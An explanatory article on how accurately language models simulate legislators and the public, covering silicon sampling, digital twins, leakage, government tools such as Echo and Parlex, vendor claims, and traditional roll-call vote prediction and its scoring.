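# Language models that simulate legislators and the public for policymakers: how accurate they are and what can go wrong

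## What is a simulated legislator or a simulated public?

A simulated legislator is a large language model told to answer as a particular member of a parliament or congress. A simulated public is a model told to answer as many different members of a population, one after another; the user then adds up the answers, as a pollster would. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow others, and they write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. A model trained on millions of news articles, speeches and forum arguments can produce a passable guess at how a retired farmer, or a Green member of the European Parliament, would respond to a question. These guesses cost little and take minutes to produce, which is much of the reason pollsters, campaigns and some officials are interested.

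A simulated public's output can look exactly like a poll. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure according to which most people trust their doctors and nurses (Key, 2026, *It's kind of like magic*). The figure came from Aaru, a New York start-up that questions AI-generated personas, and Axios did not at first label it as simulated. The difference matters because the method produces no new data, only a model's prediction of what a poll would find, as *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the forecaster Nate Silver's site, points out.

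Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) at Brigham Young University named the method silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*, which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. *Out of One, Many* responds to the common criticism that language models are biased. It argues that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has many biases at once, for and against all sorts of groups, and that the right prompt can bring out the ones that go with a given kind of person. It defines a model's algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in its output match the links in real human groups.

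They proposed four criteria. First, people should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Second, a reader should be able to work out from an answer what sort of person the prompt described. Third, the answer should follow naturally from the prompt. Fourth, the answers taken together should show the same relationships between demographics, opinions and behaviour as a real survey. They set no pass mark for any of these, but GPT-3 did well. When evaluators read short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, they judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be human-written. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and still found meaningful divergence from human samples. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that synthetic surveys do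 a poor job of estimating the public mood.

### From a persona prompt to an answer

A persona prompt is text that describes the person a model should simulate. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person, each with details from a real survey participant's record. One reads, in part, "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." The survey question follows as an unfinished sentence, which the model completes.

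At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word it could add, and these probabilities depend on the words already there. Argyle and colleagues give the example that "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true for "Can you eat". A persona shifts the probabilities in the same way. The words "In 2016, I voted for" will probably be followed by "Trump" after a description of a strong Republican and by "Clinton" after a description of a strong Democrat. In their voting study, the researchers used these probabilities directly and counted anything above 0.5 for the Republican candidate as a Republican vote. Users of today's chat models more often list the options and tell the model to choose one.

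Adding one line to the prompt can change the results a great deal. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages rose from -0.03, essentially no relation, to 0.52 when the prompt included the name of the country.

For a legislator, the prompt also has to describe the proposal. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 710 members on 47 important votes from 2024. Their persona prompt gave each member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, European group and national party. Official press releases tend to dwell on a proposal's benefits, so they instead used the speeches that each group's representative made before the vote, in random order and with the names of politicians and parties replaced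 by placeholders. The model then had to answer FOR, AGAINST or ABSTENTION, in some runs after writing out its reasoning. Political scientists have long predicted votes from ideal points, which are positions on a scale that they estimate from each member's past votes. The simulation needs only a description of the member and some account of the debate, not a voting record.

### From many answers to a poll

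Suppose a population consists of three groups that make up 30%, 45% and 25% of it, and the model gives their members an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of supporting a measure. Simulated support is each group's share times its probability, added up:

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.24 + 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.515, or 51.5%.

The model supplies the probabilities, but the shares must come from another source, such as a census or a large survey. Argyle and colleagues insisted on this because the people who write on the internet are not representative of any country's population. If the user wrongly put the shares at 40%, 40% and 20%, the same three probabilities would give 56%.

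In practice, users rarely see the 80% itself. They usually write, say, 1,000 personas, 300 of them from the group that leans in favour, ask the model once for each, and count the answers. If each answer were a random draw with an 80% chance of support, about 240 of those 300 personas would support the measure. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether answers behave like random draws, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and in 57% of cases the answer never varied. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. If the model always gave each persona its group's more likely answer, all 300 personas in the first group would support the measure, all 250 in the last would oppose it, and total support would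 be 30% or 75%, depending on which way the evenly divided group went.

Jang and colleagues found a partial workaround. When they dropped the personas and asked the model, in a single call, to describe how the public's answers would divide, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real Pew results fell from 46% to 22%.

Simulating more people does not help much either. In a real survey, a larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance in who gets picked. A larger silicon sample only gives a more precise estimate of what the model would answer, whether or not that answer is right. The user's own choices can matter far more. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, its temperature (a setting for how randomly it chooses words) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and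 the way of eliciting answers on a scale. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the models' answers were also severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

### Demographic personas and digital twins

A persona built only from demographics describes a type of person. Two women of the same age, race, state and party get the same prompt, which gives the model no reason to answer differently for them. A digital twin simulates one real person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the usual method as giving a general-purpose model rich information about that person, most often in the prompt. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions in *Twin-2K-500* so that others could build twins from them.

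The extra information makes predictions measurably more accurate. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the same people also filled in surveys. The latest version of the study, from November 2026, uses the model Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Demographic personas got 60.4% of answers right, barely better than the 59.3% scored by giving everybody the most common answer in the sample. Twins built from interviews and surveys together reached 72.8%. When the participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they repeated their first answer only 79.5% of the time, so the realistic ceiling is about 80%.

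Twins are also more flexible, because a policymaker can regroup them afterwards into, say, renters over sixty, but can't split a demographic type into individuals. However, building twins requires interviewing real people first.

### Training cutoff and leakage

A model's training text stops at a date called its training cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is the end of 2024, and a researcher tests the model by having it play every US senator on a bill from June 2024. The training text may already include the official roll call, news reports and the senators' press releases. The model could then score 98% by reproducing the published result, so the score would not show how well it predicts votes on future bills. Researchers call this problem leakage.

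Kreutner and colleagues guarded against leakage by choosing Meta's Llama 3, whose cutoff falls before the earliest vote in their data (16 January 2024). Their other model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, has no published cutoff. They thought leakage was unlikely there because Qwen predicted less well than Llama. This is weaker evidence, because a model can have seen some of the answers and still do worse overall. Answers can also leak in through the prompt. Park and colleagues had to withhold from each twin the survey questions they meant to test, and they dropped test questions that overlapped substantively with the interview.

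The cleanest check is to predict something that has not happened yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* applied this check to 14 races. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the comparison. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for averages of real polls on the same day. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

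### Four claims

Someone who offers a simulated electorate or parliament may be making any of four claims:

- the individual claim: what one given person will say, or how one legislator will vote;
- the spread claim: how opinion divides within a group, for example that 80% of its members are in favour and 20% against;
- the total claim: what share of the whole population is in favour, which pollsters call the topline;
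- the reaction claim: how any of these will change once a government announces a policy.

Evidence for one of them does not carry over to the next, as the three-group example shows. If you know only which group a person belongs to, the best way to guess individual answers is to choose "support" for everyone in the 80% group and "oppose" for everyone in the 20% group. For the middle group, a coin toss or any fixed answer works equally well. This strategy gets 66.5% of people right, but it makes two divided groups look unanimous. A simulation that drew answers at random in the correct proportions would get the spread right but match only 59.9% of individuals, because a random draw agrees with a random member of the 80% group just 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

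In real data too, accuracy on individuals can differ from accuracy on the spread of answers. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict each person well and still make the sample too uniform. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found large gains on the spread but small ones on individuals. They built simulated twins of Dutch survey participants from answers given before 2023 and compared them with the same people's later answers. With GPT-5.4, adding a person's background and relevant past answers raised exact matches from 47.8% to 53.1% and reduced the distance between the simulated and real spread of answers by about two fifths.

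A correct total is weak evidence that the estimates for the groups that make it up are correct, because errors can cancel. If the model had put support in the three groups at 60%, 50% and 44%, the total would still be 51.5%, and a minister would believe that a group 80% opposed was nearly evenly split. Simulations tend to be weak on subgroups. In the Pew report, Smith found synthetic surveys especially error-prone for some of them, including Republicans and Black adults. Shor and colleagues also report weaknesses in subgroup estimates, although people often cite these estimates as a strength of the method. Good predictions of individuals don't guarantee a good total either. In the study by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3's simulated voters agreed with their human counterparts 85% of the time for the 2012 election and 89% for 2020, but the error in the Republican share rose from 1.3 points to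 6. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so 2020 was the only one of the three elections tested that it could not have read about.

Policymakers care most about the reaction claim, which is also the claim that success on the other three supports least. A model may estimate current overall opinion correctly because its training text contains many old polls on the subject. But an announcement introduces things that no poll has covered, such as a price, a sponsor or an opposition campaign. A pollster whom Key interviewed gave the example of party leaders running around Westminster in chicken costumes, and doubted that a language model would have any reference point for the public's reaction.

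The closest thing to a test is an experiment in which some people read one message and others read a different one. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and the simulations. Demographic personas overstated the size of the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the best-informed twins by 4.9. The twins were good at telling large effects from small ones, with a correlation of 0.92, but this was across only five experiments. If a simulated public exaggerated effects fivefold in the example above, an announcement that actually moved support from 51.5% to 53.5% would appear to move it to 61.5%. An official might learn correctly which of two announcements would be more popular, but still be badly wrong about whether either would win over a majority.

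## What do governments use these simulations for?

### Testing a message before release

*Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026 by the state's technology agency, GovTech Singapore, is the fullest public account of a government building its own simulated public. It describes Echo, an app that lets public officers test a draft announcement before any citizen sees it. An officer pastes in the draft, and AI personas based on different Singaporean profiles respond as such people might. The app also reviews pictures. GovTech's example of a public message that went wrong is a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home during the pandemic. It showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children while the only man relaxed on a sofa, and the government withdrew it within days.

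GovTech built the personas from transcripts of real focus groups, and says that their responses trace back to opinions Singaporeans have expressed. Echo is therefore something like an archive of old focus groups that users can put new questions to. The agency wants one because recruiting participants, running the sessions and analysing them can take months, and the team that commissioned the sessions may never share the findings.

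The developers tried Echo on a sample Budget announcement, a 2 billion dollar top-up to the Progressive Wage Credit Scheme. Over three years, the money would pay part of the wage increases of workers who earn up to 3,000 dollars a month. The persona of a small-business owner produced objections about cost, regulation and manpower. Another, which GovTech calls the critical intellectual, produced a question about what would change structurally after the three years. GovTech says these call for different work, because a communications team can answer the cost objection by explaining more clearly what support employers will get and when, but the structural question is about the policy, and better wording may not answer it.

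None of this shows that real Singaporeans would react the same way. GovTech doesn't describe comparing the personas' reactions with those of a fresh focus group that read the same draft. The owner persona did repeat concerns that employers had raised in earlier sessions, but GovTech built its personas from that kind of material, so the match is weak evidence that the personas are accurate.

GovTech says, though, that Echo's personas do not represent public opinion, that they generate "hypotheses, not conclusions", and that the aim is sharper focus groups rather than fewer conversations with the public. Used this way, Echo doesn't depend on any of the four claims in the previous section. It only has to raise an occasional objection that the drafters had missed, and they can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. The greater danger is that Echo raises no objections, and a hurried officer takes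 this as a sign that the draft is safe and skips the focus group. The only safeguard against this is GovTech's advice.

Political campaigns want the same for their own messages. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team studied when parties can use simulated focus groups.

### Anticipating ministers and legislators

In May 2025 Steerpike, the pseudonymous gossip columnist of the British magazine *The Spectator*, reported that civil servants were trying out policy ideas on AI versions of their own ministers (*Civil servants turn to AI ministers to test policy plans*, 2025). A start-up, Nostrada.ai, builds each "clone" from the politician's social media posts, press release quotes and words in Parliament. Users can chat with the clone to see how it responds to a proposal.

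The evidence is thin and shows at most that some officials opened accounts. Steerpike wrote that people from the Department for Education, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office had been "clocked signing up", but an official can sign up out of curiosity and never come back. The column doesn't name any officials, cite a document, give the number of users, describe a policy that anyone tested or include a reply from the government. It also doesn't measure how often a clone's answer matches the minister's.

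The clones may also do the job poorly, because Nostrada.ai works from ministers' public statements, which often defend a line the whole government had agreed, while a civil servant wants to know what the minister will say in private. Anyone who types an unannounced policy into an outside company's website has also disclosed it. Steerpike mentions that Scottish government guidance tells staff not to enter terms that could give away future policy into generative AI tools.

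The British government has described Parlex, its own tool for gauging Parliament, in conflicting ways. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built the tool. DSIT's *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis* presents it as a way to see how Parliament might react to a policy if it debated the policy tomorrow. *UK Government to use AI to predict MP response to policy*, published in the Scottish political magazine Holyrood in early 2025, mentioned a test on 20mph speed limits and low-traffic neighbourhoods. But in October 2025, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament in a written answer that Parlex did not involve "a novel forecasting system" and called it a search and analysis tool (reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament, 2025).

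The technical details support Murray. According to DSIT's December 2025 transparency record, the software takes in new text every day from Hansard, the official record of debates, and from other parliamentary sources. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to an official's query and returns the passages with the closest numbers. GPT-4o then summarises them, with links to the originals. About 400 civil servants had registered for the pilot, some to prepare ministers for debates and others to find out what members thought of bills they were working on.

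Parlex finds what legislators have said instead of simulating them, and the official does the forecasting. Its guidance says it is not meant to predict the outcome of bills, policies or elections, and that it may miss tone and the wider political context. On accuracy, DSIT said in the record that it was still evaluating the tool. The only result on the forecasting page is time saved. Three users took one to three minutes to research a parliamentarian, which they thought would otherwise have taken 30 to 60 minutes.

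In *Beyond Replay*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues at the University of Nottingham and a company called Strategic Innovation used language models to generate whole debates. They took a question on ultra-processed food and public health that the House of Lords had debated on 26 October 2023, and asked three models to write the exchange in the style of Hansard, with speakers from different parties. Two were general models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and the third was GovernmentGPT, which has extra training on Hansard. The result sounds like Parliament, but one simulated speaker cites a new report from Public Health England, an agency that the government had abolished two years before the real debate. The researchers give no figures for how closely the simulations match the original. Any such figures would be harder to interpret because both general models came out in 2025 and may have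 trained on the transcript. The team plans to add the views of farmers and consumers, and to let users change a scenario to see what happens.

The University of Birmingham's *Simulating Politics* describes a project at a similar stage. The team is building a digital twin of negotiations in the Council of the EU from annotated transcripts, and lists policy forecasting and training civil servants as possible later uses. Training requires less accuracy than forecasting, since a trainee can learn from a plausible negotiation even if it doesn't match what would really happen.

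### Polling a synthetic population

The French company Emotia has developed Pollitics, a system for putting questions to an artificial population. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (Petit and Pachot, 2025) describes a method for building one. Many methods start from records of real individuals, which Emotia rarely has, but it can usually get official percentages, such as the share of people in each age group or income bracket. Petit and Pachot therefore use constraint programming, in which software searches for a solution that obeys a list of rules. Some rules require the whole population to match the official percentages, and others exclude impossible individuals, such as a retired child. The software creates people in batches, each filling gaps left by earlier ones. A language model then supplies the synthetic people's reasons and behaviour.

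To show why exact matching matters, Petit and Pachot invented a population of 100,000 with four age groups and four locations. Everyone chooses A, B or "don't know", and each person's chance of choosing A is the average of a figure for their age and a figure for their location. The age figures average 30% and the location figures average 29%, so true support for A is 29.5%. Samples with random ages and locations gave strongly biased estimates, while samples that matched both distributions had almost no error.

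This test assumes that the voting probabilities are known perfectly. In the previous section's three-group example, Pollitics would get the size of each group right, but a language model would still have to estimate the support within each group. Petit and Pachot checked their populations against official demographic sources, which tests the group sizes but not the opinions.

Two reported applications are a polling prototype and a set of more than 55,000 synthetic people across 570 municipalities for local economic modelling. That is fewer than 100 people per municipality on average, so each one represents about 1% of the local population. Exact demographics probably matter more for economic modelling than for polling, because much of a local economy depends on facts in official statistics, such as the number of working-age people. Neither application is evidence that an official acted on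 the output.

Emotia has also used Pollitics in Georgia, in a joint study with a university in Tbilisi. Business and Technology University (2026) argues that repeated national surveys are impractical in a country with a small population and limited budgets. It presents the synthetic population as a way to test assumptions before paying for fieldwork, not as a replacement for real data. The study's stated aim was to show that the tool is valid, and the vendor was a partner, so it is not an independent test. Models have probably been trained on less text about public opinion in Georgia than in France or the United States, so the method may most need checking in the countries that would save the most by using it.

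### What vendors offer public bodies

Companies that sell simulations claim more for them than GovTech does. The PSC, a British consultancy that works with public services, builds AI "representatives" from real interviews and workshops. Its *Top Use Cases for Synthetic User Research* proposes that officials use them to score policy options on criteria such as cost and fairness, and to make sure that minority views aren't lost. It says that the synthetic scores in one pilot "closely matched real workshop results", but this is a sales claim, published without the scores or the number of options or participants. The subgroup errors in the Pew report also cast doubt on the promise about minority views, although The PSC starts from richer material than the synthetic surveys in that report did.

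The PSC is more cautious in *Synthetic Research is Happening*, where it concedes that models can appear more confident than the evidence justifies. It adds that simulating small or hard-to-reach groups offers some of the biggest potential and the biggest risk, since mistakes there often affect vulnerable people. It also groups products by what they are based on. Electric Twin builds audiences from a client's own data, Synthetic Users relies on general models, and Artificial Societies simulates how people in a population influence one another. A product's basis may be the most useful thing for a public body to ask a vendor about, because a product with no data on the people it simulates can only return a general model's assumptions about them.

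Electric Twin is the vendor with the closest ties to the British government. Its founders are Ben Warner, formerly the prime minister's chief adviser on digital and data, and Alex Cooper, who helped set up the country's mass Covid testing. Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, advises it on ethics, as CMOtech UK reported. The company has raised 14 million dollars, according to Research Live's *Electric Twin raises $10m in funding round*. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Warner justifies the product by arguing that officials often have to decide without evidence. While working on the prime minister's plan for a green industrial revolution, he kept finding questions with no survey data and no time to collect any.

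Even so, the same interview describes Whitehall as "a hard sell", and the customers that CMOtech UK names are a newspaper publisher, News UK, and a mobile phone company, Lebara. Electric Twin has a published accuracy study. Its two researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but Electric Twin paid for the work and both researchers hold shares in the company.

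Gallup, the American polling company, is also testing simulated answers. It still considers surveys of real people, which it sells, the most appropriate method for official statistics.

### Sorting real replies and replacing them

The team behind Parlex also built Consult, which summarises replies written by real people and organisations and does not simulate the public. DSIT describes it as a tool that finds the topics in responses to government consultations and displays them on a dashboard.

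The UK government has published accuracy figures for Consult. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes its use on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. It agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, since matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reviewer misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, slightly better than the 0.74 the groups scored against each other.

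One risk of Consult is that a citizen's letter might reach no human reader. In *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, DSIT said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually. But an official who doubts a theme can still open the replies behind it. Parlex's summaries can also be checked, because they link to what members said. Officials can't check a simulated reply this way, because it has no original.

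One of the PSC's proposals blurs this line. It would turn the replies to a consultation into composite representatives, such as one for industry and one for individual citizens. Officials could bring these representatives back when the policy had developed further, to comment on a version that the people who replied had never seen.

It is unclear whether any government has simulated people instead of consulting them. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) warns that simulated consultation could gradually replace real consultation, especially when budgets are tight, but it names no government where this has happened. The UK's 2026 plan to cut consultation duties would remove some of the legal obstacles to replacing consultation there.

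The uses found so far are of four kinds, and each needs something different from the model:

- **Message testing**, as with Echo, needs only objections that are worth checking with real people.
- **Anticipating ministers or legislators** needs the individual claim. The evidence that officials use simulations for this is a gossip column.
- **Forecasting opinion**, which Pollitics and Electric Twin offer, needs the total claim and, for a new policy, the reaction claim as well. The result also has to keep its label, which the Aaru figure in Axios did not.
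- **Replacing engagement** would need all four claims at once, and so far it appears only in vendors' proposals and critics' warnings.

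## How well do established models predict how legislators vote?

An official who puts a draft policy to an AI copy of a minister wants to know what that minister will do. Political scientists have worked on a narrower version of this problem since the 1980s, using roll-call votes, in which a legislature records each member's choice. Their models reproduce about nine in ten of the votes in modern US Congresses, but the researchers had already given the models those votes. The models are less accurate on votes they were not given, and they did poorly for 2015 and 2016, so the standard for a simulated legislator to match is lower than the nine-in-ten figure suggests.

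### The spatial model of voting

The spatial model of voting places policies on a line, usually running from left to right. Each legislator has a preferred position on that line, called an ideal point, and likes a policy less the further it is from that point. A vote is a choice between the policy that will result if the bill passes and the policy that will result if it fails, and legislators tend to vote for whichever is closer to their ideal point.

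They only tend to, because the line leaves things out, such as a favour owed to a colleague or a factory in the member's district. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, measure a legislator's dislike of a policy as the square of its distance from the ideal point, and add a random term for everything else. The chance that a member votes yea (yes) is then

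P(yea) = Φ(βx − α)

Here x is the member's ideal point, and Φ is the function that turns any number into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Φ(0) is 0.5, and larger numbers give probabilities closer to 1. α and β describe the bill. If β is positive, the bill moves policy to the right, so members further right are more likely to support it. If β is close to zero, a member's position is almost no help in predicting their vote. A higher α lowers everyone's chance of voting yea.

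Take a bill with β = 1.5 and α = 0.3:

- A member at 0.8, on the right, gets 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.9, and Φ(0.9) is 0.82.
- A member at 0.1, near the centre, gets −0.15, which gives 0.44.
- A member at −0.8, on the left, gets −1.5, which gives 0.07.

Someone at 0.2, which is α divided by β, has a chance of exactly one half.

These numbers come from a member's distances to the old and new policies. If the random term has a standard deviation of 1, the bill would move policy from −0.175 to 0.575. The member at 0.8 is 0.225 from the new policy and 0.975 from the old one. The squares of those distances are about 0.05 and 0.95, and their difference is the 0.9 that went into Φ.

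### From voting records to ideal points

Researchers can't observe x, β or α directly, so they estimate them from a table with a row for each member, a column for each vote, and a yea or nay in each cell. They infer that members who usually vote together are close to each other on the line. For the 105th Senate (1997–98), which had 100 members and 534 non-unanimous votes, they must estimate 100 ideal points and two numbers for each vote, or 1,168 unknowns in total.

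The best-known procedure is NOMINATE, which the American political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began developing in the early 1980s. The software holds the bills fixed and looks for the ideal points that make the recorded votes most likely, then holds the members fixed and adjusts the bills, and repeats this until the estimates settle. Unlike the squared-distance model above, NOMINATE assumes that a member who is very far from both options hardly cares which one wins. A later version, DW-NOMINATE, puts members of different Congresses on the same scale. The *About the project* page on Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, compares the result to a road map, where the closeness of two legislators shows how similar their voting records are.

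Clinton and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best estimate. The computer starts from arbitrary values, then alternates many thousands of times between drawing plausible ideal points given the bills and plausible values for the bills given the ideal points. The share of draws in which something is true estimates its probability. In the 106th Senate (1999–2000), Susan Collins was the 50th senator from the left in 98% of the draws. The identity of the 33rd senator, who matters when Congress tries to override a president's veto, was much less certain. No one had more than a 12% chance of being 33rd, although the method located that position quite precisely. Someone counting votes could therefore know how moderate a bill had to be but not which senator to persuade.

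The choice of method usually makes little difference. For the 106th House of Representatives, Clinton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between their ideal points and NOMINATE's.

A legislator's ideal point is estimated from votes and may not match what the legislator believes. Clinton and colleagues warn that if leaders put pressure on a whole party, the model attributes the effect to the members' positions and makes the two parties look further apart than they are. Protest votes can distort the estimates in the other direction, because a model that places members on a single line doesn't distinguish those who vote nay because a bill doesn't go far enough from those who vote nay because it goes too far. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, built a model that allows for protest votes, which they define as votes by majority-party members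 against bills they prefer to the status quo.

The University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* puts protest votes at about 1% to 3% of the total, but they had a large effect on how standard models ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the other progressive Democrats known as the Squad. Those models ranked them between the 56th and the 187th most liberal members of the House. After a correction for protest votes, they were six of the seven most liberal. Voteview lists the votes on which NOMINATE gave four of them, on average, less than a 40% chance of voting as they did. Protest votes rarely change the outcome, but a forecast that treated these members as moderates would predict that they support compromises they actually reject.

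### Why a good fit is not a forecast

A model's classification rate is the share of votes for which it gave a probability above one half to the choice the member made. Clinton and colleagues got 89.9% for the 444,326 individual votes in their analysis of the 106th House. Voteview's *Current Versus Past DW-NOMINATE Scores* (2015) reports 90% or better for the most recent Congresses at the time. *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (Leibon, Pauls and colleagues, 2011) reports a rate above 80% for NOMINATE over the whole history of Congress.

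All of these figures measure how well the formula fits known votes. The software estimated each bill's β and α from the members' votes on that bill, and the classification rate is the share of those same votes that the formula reproduces.

A new bill has no β or α yet, so knowing that a member sits at 0.8 isn't enough to predict the member's vote. If the bill moves policy to the right, as in the example above, the member has an 82% chance of voting yea. If it moves policy equally far to the left, with β = −1.5 and α still 0.3, the chance is 29%. This is why Gerrish and Blei (2011), in *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text*, say that traditional ideal-point models can fill in missing votes but can't predict votes on future bills.

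Filling in missing votes can still be useful. If 60 members have announced how they will vote, their announcements are enough to estimate β and α roughly, and the formula then gives a probability for everyone else. However, a minister considering a policy in private has no announcements to work from.

The published scores can also cause leakage, the problem described earlier in which a model has access to the test's answers. Voteview estimates a member's score from their entire voting history and recalculates it when a new Congress is added. If a researcher uses a score downloaded in 2016 to "predict" a vote from 2014, that score already depends on the 2014 vote.

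### How to score a prediction

Suppose the House passes a bill by 260 votes to 175, with yea votes from all 235 members of the majority party and 25 of the 200 opposition members. The simplest measure of a prediction is its accuracy, the share of votes it gets right. Guessing that everyone votes yea gets 175 votes wrong, for an accuracy of 59.8%.

The party-line baseline predicts that every member votes as most of their party does. It is wrong only about the 25 who crossed over, so it scores 94.3%. Suppose a statistical model correctly identifies 12 of those 25 but also wrongly predicts that seven other opposition members will cross over. The model makes 20 errors and scores 95.4%, only 1.1 percentage points above the baseline.

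Proportional reduction in error makes the comparison with a simple guess part of the score. It asks what share of the errors disappear, compared with guessing that everyone takes the winning side:

reduction in error = (votes on the losing side − the prediction's errors) ÷ votes on the losing side

The model scores (175 − 20) ÷ 175 = 0.89, and the party line scores (175 − 25) ÷ 175 = 0.86.

The third measure, weighted F1, is the average of a score for yea and a score for nay, each weighted by how many members cast that vote. The yea score is twice the number of correct yea predictions, divided by that doubled number plus the total number of errors. The nay score is calculated the same way. The guess that everyone votes yea scores 0.75 on the yeas and zero on the nays, so its weighted F1 is only 0.45.

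| Prediction for the 260–175 vote | Errors | Accuracy | Reduction in error | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes yea | 175 | 59.8% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Party line | 25 | 94.3% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Model | 20 | 95.4% | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The measures differ most on lopsided votes. If a bill passes by 400 to 35, guessing yea for everyone gives an accuracy of 92% and a weighted F1 of 0.88, but the reduction in error is zero. A study that includes many such votes can therefore report high accuracy for a model that has learned little. Researchers partly avoid this by dropping the most one-sided votes. Leibon and colleagues removed votes where the minority was under 2.5%, as Poole and Rosenthal do, and reported the reduction in error as well as accuracy.

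The party-line baseline in the table uses hindsight, because it assumes we know how most of each party voted. A forecaster would have to predict this, although party leaders' statements usually make it obvious, and then predict who will break ranks. Predicting defections hardly matters when a bill passes by 85 votes, but if the majority has only 220 of 435 seats and the opposition is united, three defections are enough to defeat a bill.

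### Predicting votes from the text of a bill

Gerrish and Blei tried to estimate a new bill's β and α from its words. They first fitted an ordinary ideal-point model to past votes to get β and α for each past bill. They then used a regression to learn which words and phrases, up to five words long, went with which values. Given the text of a new bill, the regression estimates its β and α, and the ideal-point formula uses them to predict how each legislator will vote. In a second version, the software sorts the words into 64 topics and links these topics, instead of single phrases, to β and α.

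They tested both on twelve years of votes in the House and Senate, hiding some bills and predicting the votes on them. The regression got 90% right and the topic version 89%, while guessing yea every time would have got 85%. In a harder test, they trained the models on the early months of a Congress and predicted votes in the next three months. The regression got 88.1% right and the topic version 87.0%. So the text helps, but accuracy is high mainly because most votes are yeas.

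*An Embedding Model for Predicting Roll-Call Votes* (Kraft, Jain and Rush, 2016) describes each legislator with ten numbers instead of a single ideal point. Its model gives every word a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning, averages the lists for all the words in a bill, and is trained to match bills with the members likely to support them. The model predicted 90.6% of votes correctly, compared with 84.5% for always guessing yea.

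Without the extra numbers, accuracy fell. When Kraft and colleagues described each legislator with a single number, the model predicted 83.1% of votes correctly, which is worse than always guessing yea. A single left-right line can't represent both divisions between the parties and divisions within them. They illustrate this with two imaginary bills in the Congress of 2007–08. A bill containing only the word "enterprise" would have divided the parties from each other, while one containing only "science" would have divided each party internally.

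Their model was still much better at predicting yeas than nays. Its F1 score for the less common answer, usually nay, averaged only 0.645. For an official who wants to know where opposition will come from, that score matters more than the 90.6%.

A single left-right dimension fits modern Congresses very well once the votes are known, but it predicts votes badly when the model has only the text to go on. In *Policy and the structure of roll call voting in the US house*, de Marchi, Dorsey and Ensley (2020) tested predictions of final-passage votes that they had held back. They found that a bill's topic and committee were useful, while members' ideology scores had little predictive power. The left-right dimension therefore seems much better at summarizing past votes than at predicting how Congress will divide over a particular proposal.

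Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, combined a newer kind of text model with campaign donation records and predicted votes with over 90% accuracy. He found that the interests funding a member's campaigns helped predict votes in both chambers, separately from the member's party.

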